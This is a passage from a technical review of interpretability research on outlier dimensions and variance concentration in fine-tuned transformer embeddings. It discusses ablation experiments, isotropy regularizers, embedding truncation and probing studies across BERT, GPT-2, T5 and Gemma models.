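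The spikes may be indirectly linked to particular coordinates, because many of them are LayerNorm gains, and each gain belongs to one coordinate. Gains make up only about 0.02% of a layer's weights but account for 37 of the 120 spikes formed by taking the ten largest from each of BERT's 12 layers. However, the method may exaggerate their share. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they subtracted the average from the saved weights before decomposing them. If they didn't, the leading direction would be close to the pre-trained weights, and the spikes would mark weights that were already large, as LayerNorm gains usually are. They leave the cause of the spikes open and do not report which coordinates the gains belong to.

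### Room left free by pre-training

Fine-tuning might also reuse coordinates that vary a lot in the pre-trained model but do little for next-word prediction. The smallest GPT-2 has high-variance directions like this. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in its final layer. Removing all variation along them, while keeping their average values, had practically no effect on next-word prediction in a sample passage. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269.

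Quemy also moved the final hidden state of pre-trained GPT-2 the same small distance along different directions and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The average change was 0.12 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions) along the eight highest-variance directions, 0.56 along random directions, and 6.0 along the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive. The highest-variance directions therefore influence this model's output less than random directions do.

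This seems to conflict with the view that outlier dimensions help to predict frequent words. Separating a coordinate's average from its variation resolves part of the conflict. A coordinate with a large constant value can push every prediction towards common words, which may be the effect that Macocco and colleagues found, whereas Quemy left such constants in place. Quemy also found almost no correlation between GPT-2's top directions and token frequency, while Puccetti and colleagues found a correlation with frequency in BERT and RoBERTa. The frequent-word explanation may therefore hold for some models but not for the variation in GPT-2's final layer.

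The "free room" explanation is still incomplete. The classification loss doesn't penalize damage to next-word prediction, so it doesn't directly favor directions that the old task did not need. It is more likely that these coordinates have an advantage because their values are already large. GPT-2's top coordinate had a standard deviation of about 25 before fine-tuning. If the class averages differed by only a fifth of that, the gap would be 5 units. Another coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 2 units would separate the classes far better. But the head's early updates put the most weight on the coordinates with the largest gaps, so the noisier coordinate would get more weight, and training would then widen the gap there. Adam weakens this effect by making the head's steps more equal across coordinates, but a large coordinate still contributes more to the score for the same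 weight.

If this is right, the principal outlier dimension should work best in models that had a very large outlier before fine-tuning. The figures from Rudman and colleagues partly fit this prediction. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 had by far the highest top variance, and it had the smallest average loss of accuracy. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa had the lowest variances and the largest losses. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between higher initial variance and smaller loss is 0.83. After correcting for guessing, it falls to 0.57, which could easily be chance with so few models. The four decoders also have the four highest initial variances, so the pattern could reflect architecture instead.

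The idea of unused high-variance directions fits Pythia less well. Quemy found that the variance in Pythia-70M is spread across many directions, with 309 of 512 needed to account for 90% of it, and that the high-variance directions are largely the same ones that matter for prediction. If the larger Pythia models are similar, their success with one coordinate on three of the five tasks needs another explanation.

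## What removing or restraining the dominant dimensions does

If a classifier can accurately predict the label from one coordinate, that coordinate contains information about the label, but the model may not use it to produce its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the coordinate and see whether the model's answers change.

### Information that a model does not use

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a mismatch between the layers of a vision transformer where information could be decoded and those where it affected the answer. They fine-tuned the model, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count shapes. In the final layers, a linear rule recovered the count with over 90% accuracy from the hidden state of a patch containing a shape. But when they copied such a state from an image with two shapes into an image with one, the model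 still answered "one". In the middle layers, where the rule recovered the count poorly, the same swap changed the answer to "two". They tested 20 image pairs on a single model, which shows that the mismatch can occur but not how common it is.

They suggest that in the final layers, attention no longer carries information from the patches to the classification token. A sentence embedding differs because the head takes it as input, so every coordinate can affect the output. A coordinate can still go unused if the head gives it almost no weight.

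*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for features in a model's activations. Removing those that mattered to both a linear probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. A probe can therefore be accurate partly because of features that hardly affect the model's behaviour.

### Replacing one coordinate in the last layer

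The most direct test for a fine-tuned classifier is to replace one coordinate of the sentence embedding by its average and leave everything else alone. With a linear two-class head, the effect is easy to calculate. If $a_i$ is entry $i$ of $w_1-w_0$, the replacement changes the score difference by

$$-a_i\,(h_i-\mu_i).$$

Suppose coordinate 138 has a mean of 10, and a review has a value of 48.3 at that coordinate and a score difference of 2.0 in favour of "positive". If $a_{138}$ is 0.06, replacing the value with the mean subtracts 2.3 from the score difference, and the answer changes to "negative". If $a_{138}$ is 0.01, the replacement subtracts only 0.38 and the answer stays the same.

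Setting the coordinate to zero is a worse test than replacing it with its mean. If a coordinate equals 40 for every review and has a weight of 0.1, setting it to zero lowers every score difference by 4. Most answers could then become "negative", even though the coordinate never helped tell reviews apart. Replacing it with its mean would change nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues more generally that zero is an arbitrary value for a model's components, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that the mean better represents missing information.

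Replacing a coordinate with its mean can also introduce an unusual value, because if the coordinate's values form two tight clusters, the mean falls between them, where there are no real inputs. In an early layer, this could disturb later computation. It is not a problem in the last layer, because a linear head only multiplies and adds. If the classes are unequal in size, the mean also lies closer to the larger class. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes instead using the constant that gives the lowest loss.

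This replacement test would distinguish the two patterns that the one-coordinate results suggest. If GPT-2's principal outlier dimension carries nearly all of the class signal, replacing it should reduce accuracy to about the share of examples in the largest class. If a hundred coordinates in BERT carry equal copies of the signal, replacing one removes 1% of it and should change almost no answers, even if that coordinate alone predicts the label very well. Rudman and colleagues report no removal or replacement test, so their claim that the principal outlier dimension drives the model's decisions remains untested.

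*IsoBN* (Zhou, Lin and Ren, 2020) reports a measurement that comes close to this test, but for a direction instead of a coordinate. The paper divides the variance of the class scores in BERT and RoBERTa among the principal components of the embeddings. The first component accounted for over 90% of that variance on average throughout fine-tuning. Replacing it with its mean would therefore remove most of the variation in the scores, so these models use their dominant direction. A separate classifier fitted to the same embeddings gave the top components less weight, which suggests that other directions also contained useful information.

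The head barely moved from its random starting weights. For RoBERTa on the grammar task CoLA, the cosine similarity between the initial and final weights was 0.9997, measured within the ten highest-variance directions. If the head stays close to its starting weights, the embeddings have to separate along a largely random direction. This fits the idea that many coordinates in BERT carry copies of one signal.

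### Disabling coordinates in every layer

In the best-known removal experiment, which is much more drastic, Kovaleva and colleagues set the LayerNorm factor and offset of an outlier coordinate to zero in all 12 layers of BERT. The table gives the full model's score on each of the five tasks and the change in points after disabling coordinates 308 and 381.

| | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
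| Full model | 92.5 | 90.6 | 61.7 | 87.2 | 89.8 |
| 308 disabled after fine-tuning | −0.6 | −1.9 | −7.2 | −10.5 | −1.0 |
| 381 disabled after fine-tuning | −3.4 | −7.3 | −5.0 | −4.6 | −10.8 |
| Both disabled after fine-tuning | −20.8 | −12.2 | −10.0 | −8.6 | −13.0 |
| Both disabled before fine-tuning | −1.7 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuned models per task and found similar or larger losses. Disabling both coordinates lowered the SST-2 score from 92.8 (standard deviation 0.5) to 76.0 (2.4), and the QNLI score from 91.4 (0.1) to 74.5 (1.3). The MRPC score fell from 84.3 to 55.1 (16.3), which is worse than always answering "same meaning". This may be because nearly all answers shifted to the wrong class in some runs, which can happen when a coordinate with a large mean is set to zero.

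Disabling a coordinate in every layer also disrupts later computation, such as attention, so these losses don't show that coordinates 308 and 381 store the label. In the full model, many tokens attend strongly to the same few tokens, often punctuation or special tokens. In the example Puccetti and colleagues plotted, this pattern vanished when they disabled the outliers. When they disabled coordinate 381 in different layers of a model fine-tuned on the three-class task MNLI, the damage was greatest in layers 4 to 6, well before the classification head.

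Kovaleva and colleagues also tested how the number of disabled layers affected pre-trained BERT's loss at predicting hidden words. Disabling both coordinates in the last layer alone did not disrupt the model. Disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.67, and disabling them in all 12 raised it to 4.53. Disabling six coordinates throughout a large GPT-2 multiplied perplexity by more than 300, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel found only a tiny effect in the final layer of a smaller GPT-2. All of these layer comparisons except the one on MNLI measure word prediction, so a last-layer coordinate could still matter to a classifier.

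For the last row of the table, the researchers disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, and the model recovered nearly all of its classification accuracy. BERT can therefore learn these tasks without coordinates 308 and 381, although a model that learned the tasks with those coordinates depends on them somewhere in its computation.

The damage also depends on the task. Puccetti and colleagues found that disabling two outlier coordinates in a vision transformer lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% when it sorted images into 100 classes, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% when it sorted them into ten. They suggest that a model can place a few classes so far apart that it can still tell them apart without the outliers.

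### Removing the strongest or weakest directions

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, removed directions from the final embeddings, leaving the earlier computation unchanged. They used STS-B, a dataset of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The model's rating is the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings, with no classification head. The score is the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

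One experiment subtracted the mean embedding, computed the principal components, and deleted either the 12 with the most variance or the 100 or 700 with the least. Once the mean is subtracted, deleting a component is the same as replacing it with its average, so the experiment tests the effect of doing this to groups of directions in the last layer.

| Model | Unchanged | Mean subtracted | Top 12 removed | Weakest 100 removed | Weakest 700 removed |
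|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pre-trained | 54.14 | 59.70 | 69.20 | – | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.41 | 84.94 | 82.14 | 84.93 | 82.93 |
| RoBERTa, pre-trained | 33.99 | 37.66 | 65.99 | – | – |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.08 | 81.34 | 79.71 | 81.66 | 78.59 |

Removing the top 12 directions greatly helped the pre-trained models and slightly hurt the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, these directions mostly added variation that had little to do with sentence similarity and obscured more useful directions. After fine-tuning, they contained information about the task.

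Rajaee and Pilehvar go further and claim that the fine-tuned models "heavily rely on a few top directions". Their BERT results give this some support, since removing the 12 strongest directions lowered the score more than removing the 700 weakest. But even without the top 12, BERT kept 97% of its score. RoBERTa showed the opposite order, losing 1.4 points without the top 12 and 2.5 points without the weakest 700. Much of the information must therefore lie outside the top 12 directions. Removing the weakest 700 still leaves 68 directions, so the small loss doesn't show that 12 are enough. The scores also have no measure of spread, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret.

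A second version of the experiment had a much larger effect. The researchers grouped the embeddings into 27 clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean, which removes the differences between cluster averages. This lowered fine-tuned BERT's score from 84.41 to 80.10. Removing the top 12 directions within each cluster then lowered it to 64.43, while removing the weakest 700 instead lowered it to 75.10. The larger effect may not be stronger evidence of reliance on top directions, because 12 directions in each of 27 clusters can add up to 324 different ones. Two sentences in different clusters also lose different directions, which can distort the cosine between them.

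The results may not carry over to two-class tasks. A similarity score depends on how every pair of sentences compares, so it can draw on many kinds of meaning. A two-class linear head uses only one direction, so removing it could do far more damage.

### Penalising or rewarding isotropy

Instead of removing directions from a finished model, researchers can change how concentrated the variance becomes during fine-tuning. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, did this with a method called I-STAR, which adds a term to the classification loss:

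$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^\star).$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, and IsoScore* measures isotropy on a scale from 0 to 1. To compute it, they take the covariance matrix of the token vectors and find the variance $v_i$ along each of its $d$ principal components. Their remaining steps simplify to

$$N=\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad \text{IsoScore}^\star = \frac{N-1}{d-1}.$$

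$N$ is an effective number of directions. It is 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction and $d$ if the variance is spread equally across all directions. A small batch gives a poor estimate of a 768-by-768 covariance matrix, so the method blends the batch's matrix with one estimated from 250,000 token vectors.

With the extra term, training lowers the loss by raising the isotropy score if $\lambda$ is positive and by concentrating the variance further if $\lambda$ is negative.

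Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned three models on nine tasks and tried weights of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The best weight was negative in all 27 combinations of model and task. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over five seeds, without the extra term and with the best weight, for the five tasks discussed so far.

| Task | ALBERT | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.08 ± 0.24 → 93.08 ± 0.32 | 92.40 ± 0.41 → 92.65 ± 0.18 | 91.36 ± 0.15 → 91.42 ± 0.11 |
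| QNLI | 90.28 ± 0.42 → 91.41 ± 0.43 | 89.49 ± 0.30 → 89.51 ± 0.69 | 87.40 ± 0.34 → 86.25 ± 0.32 |
| RTE | 71.34 ± 0.81 → 72.56 ± 1.29 | 62.24 ± 0.48 → 62.53 ± 0.70 | 56.82 ± 0.67 → 58.05 ± 0.95 |
| MRPC | 86.96 ± 0.32 → 87.84 ± 0.43 | 86.51 ± 0.21 → 86.76 ± 0.57 | 83.68 ± 0.41 → 84.17 ± 0.35 |
| QQP | 89.98 ± 0.06 → 89.97 ± 0.06 | 90.44 ± 0.11 → 90.36 ± 0.05 | 89.57 ± 0.74 → 89.67 ± 0.08 |

I-STAR's average gain is about 0.3 points, and most of the individual gains are within the variation between seeds. On QNLI, ALBERT gained 1.1 points and DistilBERT lost 1.2, both more than four standard errors from zero. I-STAR also had more settings to tune than ordinary fine-tuning, which can produce small gains by itself.

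The list of weights did not include zero, so the 27 negative weights show that rewarding concentration worked better than penalising it, not that it worked better than doing neither. For example, DistilBERT's best weight on QNLI was negative, but ordinary fine-tuning did better.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the vector that the head receives. The penalty pools the token vectors from all layers, so training can raise the score wherever that is easiest. When Rudman and Eickhoff rewarded isotropy, mainly the early layers changed, and the later ones remained highly anisotropic. They interpret this as evidence that outlier dimensions in the last layers are crucial to the model's decisions, but it could also mean that the pooled score was easier to raise in the early layers. Applying the penalty to one layer at a time on CoLA gave no consistent pattern.

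### Evening out variance within each class

Kudrjashov and colleagues restrained the last layer directly and found that this did almost no harm. Their regularizer groups the classification token's final vectors in a batch by label. Within each class, it links the vectors into a tree with the smallest possible total length. It then keeps the most prominent links and rewards the model for making their lengths more equal.

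| Model and task | First component's share | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 83.2% → 61.1% | 0.908 ± 0.002 → 0.911 ± 0.003 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 70.0% → 51.2% | 0.608 ± 0.003 → 0.609 ± 0.002 |
| BERT, CoLA | 66.0% → 46.8% | 0.575 ± 0.002 → 0.588 ± 0.003 |

For BERT on MRPC, the score fell from 0.892 to 0.889. A variant that kept all the links left the score at 0.892 and lowered the first component's share from 73.3% to 57.6%.

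This is compatible with the I-STAR finding that pushing towards isotropy lowered accuracy, because the two methods restrain different things. I-STAR's score counts all variance, including the gap between the classes, so pushing towards isotropy works against that gap. The regularizer of Kudrjashov and colleagues compares only vectors with the same label, so it can even out the variance inside each class without reducing the gap.

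For RoBERTa on MRPC, the shares would change this way if the variance along the first component stayed the same and the total variance in all other directions roughly tripled. A linear head can ignore those other directions, so accuracy need not fall. We can't tell from the shares alone whether this happened, because the variance along the first component may also have shrunk.

The regularized model is also still far from isotropic. Its effective number of directions rose from about 1.4 to about 2.6, out of 768, and both values are below 0.003 on the IsoScore* scale. The experiment shows that a model can keep its accuracy when concentration is moderately reduced, but not whether it would do so with an even spread.

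### Rescaling and calibration

Zhou and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by making the embeddings more isotropic. Their method, isotropic batch normalization (IsoBN), rescales each coordinate just before the classifier. It shrinks coordinates that vary a lot or are strongly correlated with many others, then restores the total variance. Over seven tasks, the average score rose from 81.37 to 82.36 for BERT and from 88.16 to 88.98 for RoBERTa-large. Nearly all of the gain came from the four small datasets, where it averaged 1.6 points for BERT and 1.3 for RoBERTa-large, compared with 0.15 and 0.25 on the three large ones.

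IsoBN does not remove any information, since a linear head can cancel the rescaling with its weights. It changes training by reducing the initial advantage of coordinates that were already large. The results suggest that this could help most when there are few examples. Zhou and colleagues showed that IsoBN lowered the first component's share of variance, for example from 76% to 37% for BERT on MRPC, but they measured this on pre-trained embeddings, which may have become concentrated again during fine-tuning.

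In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) compared several other methods and found no consistent benefit. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT three times per setting and made about 100 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. Only two showed a statistically significant improvement, and chance alone would produce two or three at their 5% significance level.

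One of their methods, cosine regularization, penalises high cosine similarity between embeddings and had little effect on scores. Rudman and Eickhoff later found that it mainly shifts the mean of the embeddings without making them more isotropic. After they applied it on SST-2, the last layers of their three models had isotropy scores of 0.004 to 0.007, equivalent to only four to six effective directions. Results from cosine regularization are therefore weak evidence about the value of isotropy.

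Another method, spectrum control, pushes the singular values of a weight matrix towards a flatter distribution. This sometimes hurt performance badly. On MRPC, each of the three models gave the same answer for every sentence pair, and BERT's accuracy on QNLI fell from 88.8% to between 81% and 86%. On SST-2, however, BERT lost less than a point. Isotropy scores rose to nearly 1 in many of these runs, and Ding and colleagues conclude that isotropy and performance are negatively related.

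Their isotropy measure makes this conclusion less secure. It adds up the exponentials of the embeddings' components along each principal direction and divides the smallest sum by the largest. If all the vectors are very short, every exponential is close to 1, so the score is also close to 1, even if all the variance lies in one direction. A model whose training has failed could therefore appear isotropic even if isotropy did not cause the failure.

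### How much accuracy depends on concentration

In principle, a classifier does not need its class direction to dominate the variance. In the earlier example of two classes with averages $4s$ apart, the class direction has a variance of $5s^2$ and the best threshold is 97.7% accurate. The class direction holds 87% of the total variance if each of the other 767 directions has a variance of $0.001s^2$, but only 0.65% if each has a variance of $s^2$. The best threshold is equally accurate in both cases, although a model may need more examples to find the class direction when the irrelevant directions vary more.

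The measurements agree with this for moderate changes. When Kudrjashov and colleagues cut the first component's share of the variance by about a quarter, scores changed by −0.003 to +0.013. Using I-STAR to encourage further concentration raised scores by 0.3 points on average. Accuracy in these small encoders is therefore not very sensitive to how concentrated the variance is, as long as the gap between the classes remains. A two-class model with its last-layer variance spread over dozens of directions remains untested. The experiments also don't cover GPT-2 as a classifier, where a single coordinate seems most likely to carry the signal.

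## Evidence from larger language models and text embedding models

Rudman and colleagues tested models with at most 410 million parameters, all trained to choose between two classes. Larger models usually output text or a general-purpose vector, and the closest studies of them measure related but different things. Some researchers remove coordinates, while others look for directions in the activations or in the changes that training makes to a weight matrix. A strong direction can be spread across many coordinates rather than concentrated in one.

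### Text embeddings cut to eight coordinates

A text embedding model turns a text into a vector that other programs can use for classification, clustering or search. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, measured how well these vectors work after most of their coordinates were removed. One of the models they tested, gte-Qwen2, has 7.6 billion parameters and produces vectors with 3,584 coordinates. It receives an instruction describing the task along with each text.

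For classification, they fitted a linear classifier to the remaining coordinates and averaged the scores over five datasets, most of which had two classes. For retrieval, they ranked documents by cosine similarity to a search query. The table shows average scores for gte-Qwen2.

| What they kept | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,584 coordinates | 87.15 | 68.40 | 69.22 | 84.76 |
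| First 512 coordinates | 87.14 | 68.06 | 67.64 | 83.44 |
| First 8 coordinates | 85.73 | 56.13 | 4.78 | 66.49 |
| 8 random coordinates | 85.42 | 55.33 | 5.02 | 63.48 |
| First 2 coordinates | 76.34 | 22.88 | 0.39 | 38.43 |
| 2 random coordinates | 72.87 | 24.70 | 0.34 | 35.18 |
| Top 2 principal components | 84.86 | 38.64 | 1.45 | 33.44 |

When cut to eight coordinates, or 0.2% of the full vector, gte-Qwen2's embeddings lose only 1.4 points in classification but become useless for retrieval. If guessing scored 50 on average, the shortened embeddings would keep 96% of the full vector's gain over guessing. The effect depends on the model. E5-large, a smaller model whose prompts don't describe the task, gets steadily worse at classification as its vectors shrink.

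In gte-Qwen2, eight random coordinates work almost as well as the first eight. A random eight would include any particular coordinate only 0.2% of the time, so many coordinates must carry overlapping label information. This differs from the pattern suggested for GPT-2, where one coordinate seems to carry nearly all of the signal.

This redundancy is compatible with variance concentrated in a few directions. The top two principal components classify far better than two arbitrary coordinates. If every vector were a weighted sum of two fixed directions, almost any two coordinates would be enough to recover both weights. Real vectors also vary in other ways, which may be why about eight coordinates are needed. Fine-tuned BERT seems similar, with many coordinates carrying copies of one signal.

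Tsukagoshi and Sasano also measured isotropy on 10,000 Wikipedia texts, using an earlier version of IsoScore* that reduces to the same formula. gte-Qwen2 scored 0.0052 with classification instructions, or about 20 effective directions, and 0.0779 with instructions for retrieval queries, or about 280. The instruction alone therefore affects how concentrated the variance is, even on texts unrelated to the classification datasets.

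In a follow-up, *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) also reduced the precision of the remaining numbers. They computed the principal components for each dataset, kept two, randomly rotated that pair, and stored each number in four bits. This single byte per text kept 99.5% of gte-Qwen2's classification score, but the best one-byte version for retrieval kept 5.9%. Since the method doesn't use the labels, the directions with the most variance must already separate the classes well.

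The gap between directions and raw coordinates is much larger in Nomic, a 137-million-parameter model with 768 coordinates. With two bytes per text, four directions kept 96.5% of its classification score, while the best selection from its first coordinates kept 69.7%. Having a few dominant directions therefore doesn't ensure that a small, arbitrary set of coordinates will work well.

### Removing a random half

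*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six text encoders on 26 tasks. Randomly removing up to half of the embedding dimensions lowered retrieval and classification performance by less than 10%.

This is evidence against a single irreplaceable coordinate. Suppose a two-class model is 90% accurate and one coordinate carries all of its label information. Removing a random half of the coordinates would delete that coordinate half the time, reducing accuracy to 50%, so average accuracy would be 70%, a relative loss of 22%. If a hundred coordinates carried equal copies of the information, removing half of them would barely reduce accuracy.

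The result is much weaker evidence that a few directions are enough. Retrieval also still works after half the coordinates are removed, but it fails completely when only eight remain. Takeshita and colleagues reject the explanation that the encoders use their vector space ineffectively.

Matryoshka representation learning trains some embedding models to put the most useful information first, but this can't be the general explanation for robustness to truncation. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) concludes that ordinary embeddings are also robust, except when very little of the vector remains. None of these experiments ranks coordinates by variance or identifies the best single coordinate, so it is unclear whether the embeddings have outlier dimensions that predict labels.

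### Outlier dimensions in T5 and Flan-T5

*On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied outlier dimensions in Google's T5 and in Flan-T5, a version further trained to follow instructions. In these models, an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the answer as text, so they can classify without a classification head. The researchers identified outlier dimensions by extreme LayerNorm factors in many layers, not by variance.

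Chat models tend to keep the outlier dimensions of their base models, but within T5 and Flan-T5, the encoder and decoder generally have different ones. In Flan-T5-XXL, the largest version, dimension 550 was an outlier in 23 of the 24 decoder layers and in none of the encoder layers.

Zhao and colleagues then disabled chosen coordinates throughout the model, much as Kovaleva and colleagues had done in BERT. The table shows accuracy in percent.

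| Model | Coordinates disabled | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | none | 87.3 | 74.0 | 60.3 | 42.4 |
| Flan-T5-Small | 20 random non-outliers | 86.8 | 67.2 | 61.7 | 42.5 |
| Flan-T5-Small | 20 outliers | 67.1 | 52.7 | 45.9 | 33.3 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | none | 95.9 | 92.8 | 89.9 | 74.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 100 random non-outliers | 95.9 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 72.4 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 100 outliers | 95.3 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 65.2 |

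Outliers matter more than other coordinates in both models, but disabling 100 of them lowered Flan-T5-XXL's accuracy on the film reviews in SST-2 by only 0.6 points, which is less than the standard error. As with BERT, the larger losses on RTE and MNLI don't show that the outliers store the labels for those tasks.

Disabling four outlier dimensions lowered average accuracy by 14.7 points in T5-11B, which has no instruction tuning, and by 1.4 points in the instruction-tuned Flan-T5-XXL. The difference may be due to vector size rather than instruction tuning, because four dimensions are a much larger share of T5-11B's 1,024 than of Flan-T5-XXL's 4,096.

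### Distilling the high-variance coordinates

Zhao and colleagues also used these coordinates in distillation, where a small student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's hidden states. Their method weights errors more heavily on coordinates with a high standard deviation in the teacher. In BERT's last layer, coordinate 308 had a standard deviation of 5.04 and a weight of 8.42, while coordinate 381, the next highest, had a standard deviation of 0.96 and a weight of 1.61. These weights imply that only coordinate 308 would meet the five-times variance rule, although earlier studies treat both as outliers.

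The weighting itself helped only slightly. Compared with weighting every coordinate equally, it raised the average score by 0.2 points with GPT-2 as the student and by 0.4 points with T5-small.

In another test on SST-2, the student copied only 5% of the teacher's coordinates in each layer. Copying the 5% with the highest standard deviations gave most of the benefit of copying every coordinate, while copying the 5% with the lowest gave none. For BERT, 5% is about 38 coordinates, so the result is about high-variance coordinates in general rather than one or two outliers.

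The comparison by Zhao and colleagues also doesn't show that the low-variance coordinates contain no useful information. The loss was squared error, which is usually small on coordinates that barely vary, so these coordinates would have given the student a weak training signal even if they were informative. A run with a random 5% of coordinates would help to separate importance from redundancy, but Zhao and colleagues compare only the two extremes of variance.

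### Activation changes in Gemma 3 1B

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) studied directions in the changes that fine-tuning makes to activations. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 26 layers and 1,152 coordinates, on each of four tasks: language inference (the MultiNLI dataset), mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples each, while tool calling had only 50 training examples and 13 test examples.

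Chopra subtracted each test token's hidden state before fine-tuning from its hidden state after fine-tuning, then computed the principal components of these differences using at most 2,000 tokens. For language inference, the first component explained 79% of the variance at layer 7 and 33% at layer 22. For the other tasks, it explained 68 to 89% at layer 7 and 17 to 20% at layer 22.

The gradient argument for two-class heads doesn't extend to a model that outputs text, where every possible next token acts as a class. There are far more tokens than coordinates, so the loss can move hidden states in many directions. Next-word prediction in GPT-2 also depends on many low-variance directions.

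The concentration at layer 7 may have little to do with the task. Many models have very large activations on the first token, and even a small relative change in them could dominate the variance of the differences. Chopra does not report which tokens or coordinates produce the first component.

To interpret the main directions, Chopra used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For language inference at layer 22, six of the ten features most closely aligned with the main direction were labelled "Collateral", meaning unrelated to any skill of an AI assistant. Chopra also shifted activations along this direction, and four of the ten features that most often switched on or off concerned computer code. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs many features unrelated to the task.

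The labels are weak evidence for this. GPT-5.4-mini assigned them from automatically generated descriptions, and it was told to use "Collateral" by default for features that seemed unrelated to an assistant's abilities. The percentages are often based on only ten features, because the method selects the top ten for each direction. Chopra gives no comparison with randomly chosen features, many of which might also count as "Collateral". The share also depends on the size of the dictionary. Among the features that switched at layer 22 in the refusal task, it fell from 40% with a dictionary of 16,384 features to 10% with one of 262,144.

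### Models fine-tuned on incorrect answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) also measures directions in activations, but compares two fine-tuned copies of the same model. Zolfaghari trained one copy on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible but incorrect ones, using LoRA and at most 800 examples per copy. He then averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each text and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two copies' activations apart.

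The probe succeeded almost perfectly in all five models tested, which had between 1.4 and 9 billion parameters. Its AUC was at least 0.9997. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance.)

Effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations occupy, fell to about 1.06 in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but never fell below 60 in the two Gemma-2 models. Zolfaghari concludes that Llama and Qwen reduce the distinction between the copies to nearly one direction, while Gemma-2 spreads it over many.

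The measure doesn't support this conclusion, because it uses all the variation in the activations of both copies, not just the difference between them. Averaging over tokens could by itself create a dominant direction. Suppose the first token always has a value of 1,000 on one coordinate, and all other tokens have values near zero. The average is about 100 for a text of 10 tokens and 20 for a text of 50. The dominant direction would then mostly measure text length, which could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC 0.49 to 0.52). Zolfaghari also found a layer where 1% of the coordinates held 99.9% of the activation energy, which fits this explanation.

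The study's control experiment matters more for other research. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further copies on random data unrelated to the difference between correct and incorrect answers. A probe could tell these copies apart too, with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards in every model. Fine-tuning can therefore leave recognisable traces whatever the training data, and Zolfaghari argues that any comparison of two fine-tuned variants needs this control.

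The direction that separated the control copies had an average absolute cosine below 0.05 with the direction that separated the correct and incorrect copies. Zolfaghari takes this as evidence that the two signals are largely distinct. But each pair of training runs could leave a trace in its own direction, and the cosine would then be low even if the supposed signal of incorrectness were only such a trace. A stronger test would train several copies on each kind of answer and apply the probe to copies not used to train it.

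Chopra compared a model before and after fine-tuning, so the changes common to all four tasks could be general effects of fine-tuning. The one-coordinate results do not have this problem because Rudman and colleagues compared different inputs to the same model.

Zolfaghari's direction also failed on reworded questions, where the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.59. The copies in this test may have had different LoRA settings from the originals, so the wording might not be the only cause. Adding the direction to the activations as the model generated answers had small, inconsistent effects, which gave no clear evidence that the model uses it. Stronger interventions often produced repetitive nonsense.

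### A direction before and after reinforcement learning

A single direction can separate classes as well as the full vector, even without classification training. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gave 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions to Qwen3-0.6B. The direction between the two class averages separated the problems from the questions with 99.75% accuracy at the best layer, as did a probe that used all 1,024 coordinates. A classifier based only on word frequencies reached 96%, so the direction may mostly reflect vocabulary.

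Nabi then examined a public version of the model that had undergone reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The two groups were still perfectly separable, but the direction separating them had a cosine of only about 0.45 with the earlier one. Nabi did not train this version, so other differences between the models may have contributed to the change. The result still shows that a distinction can remain decodable while its direction changes.

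### Rank-one weight changes

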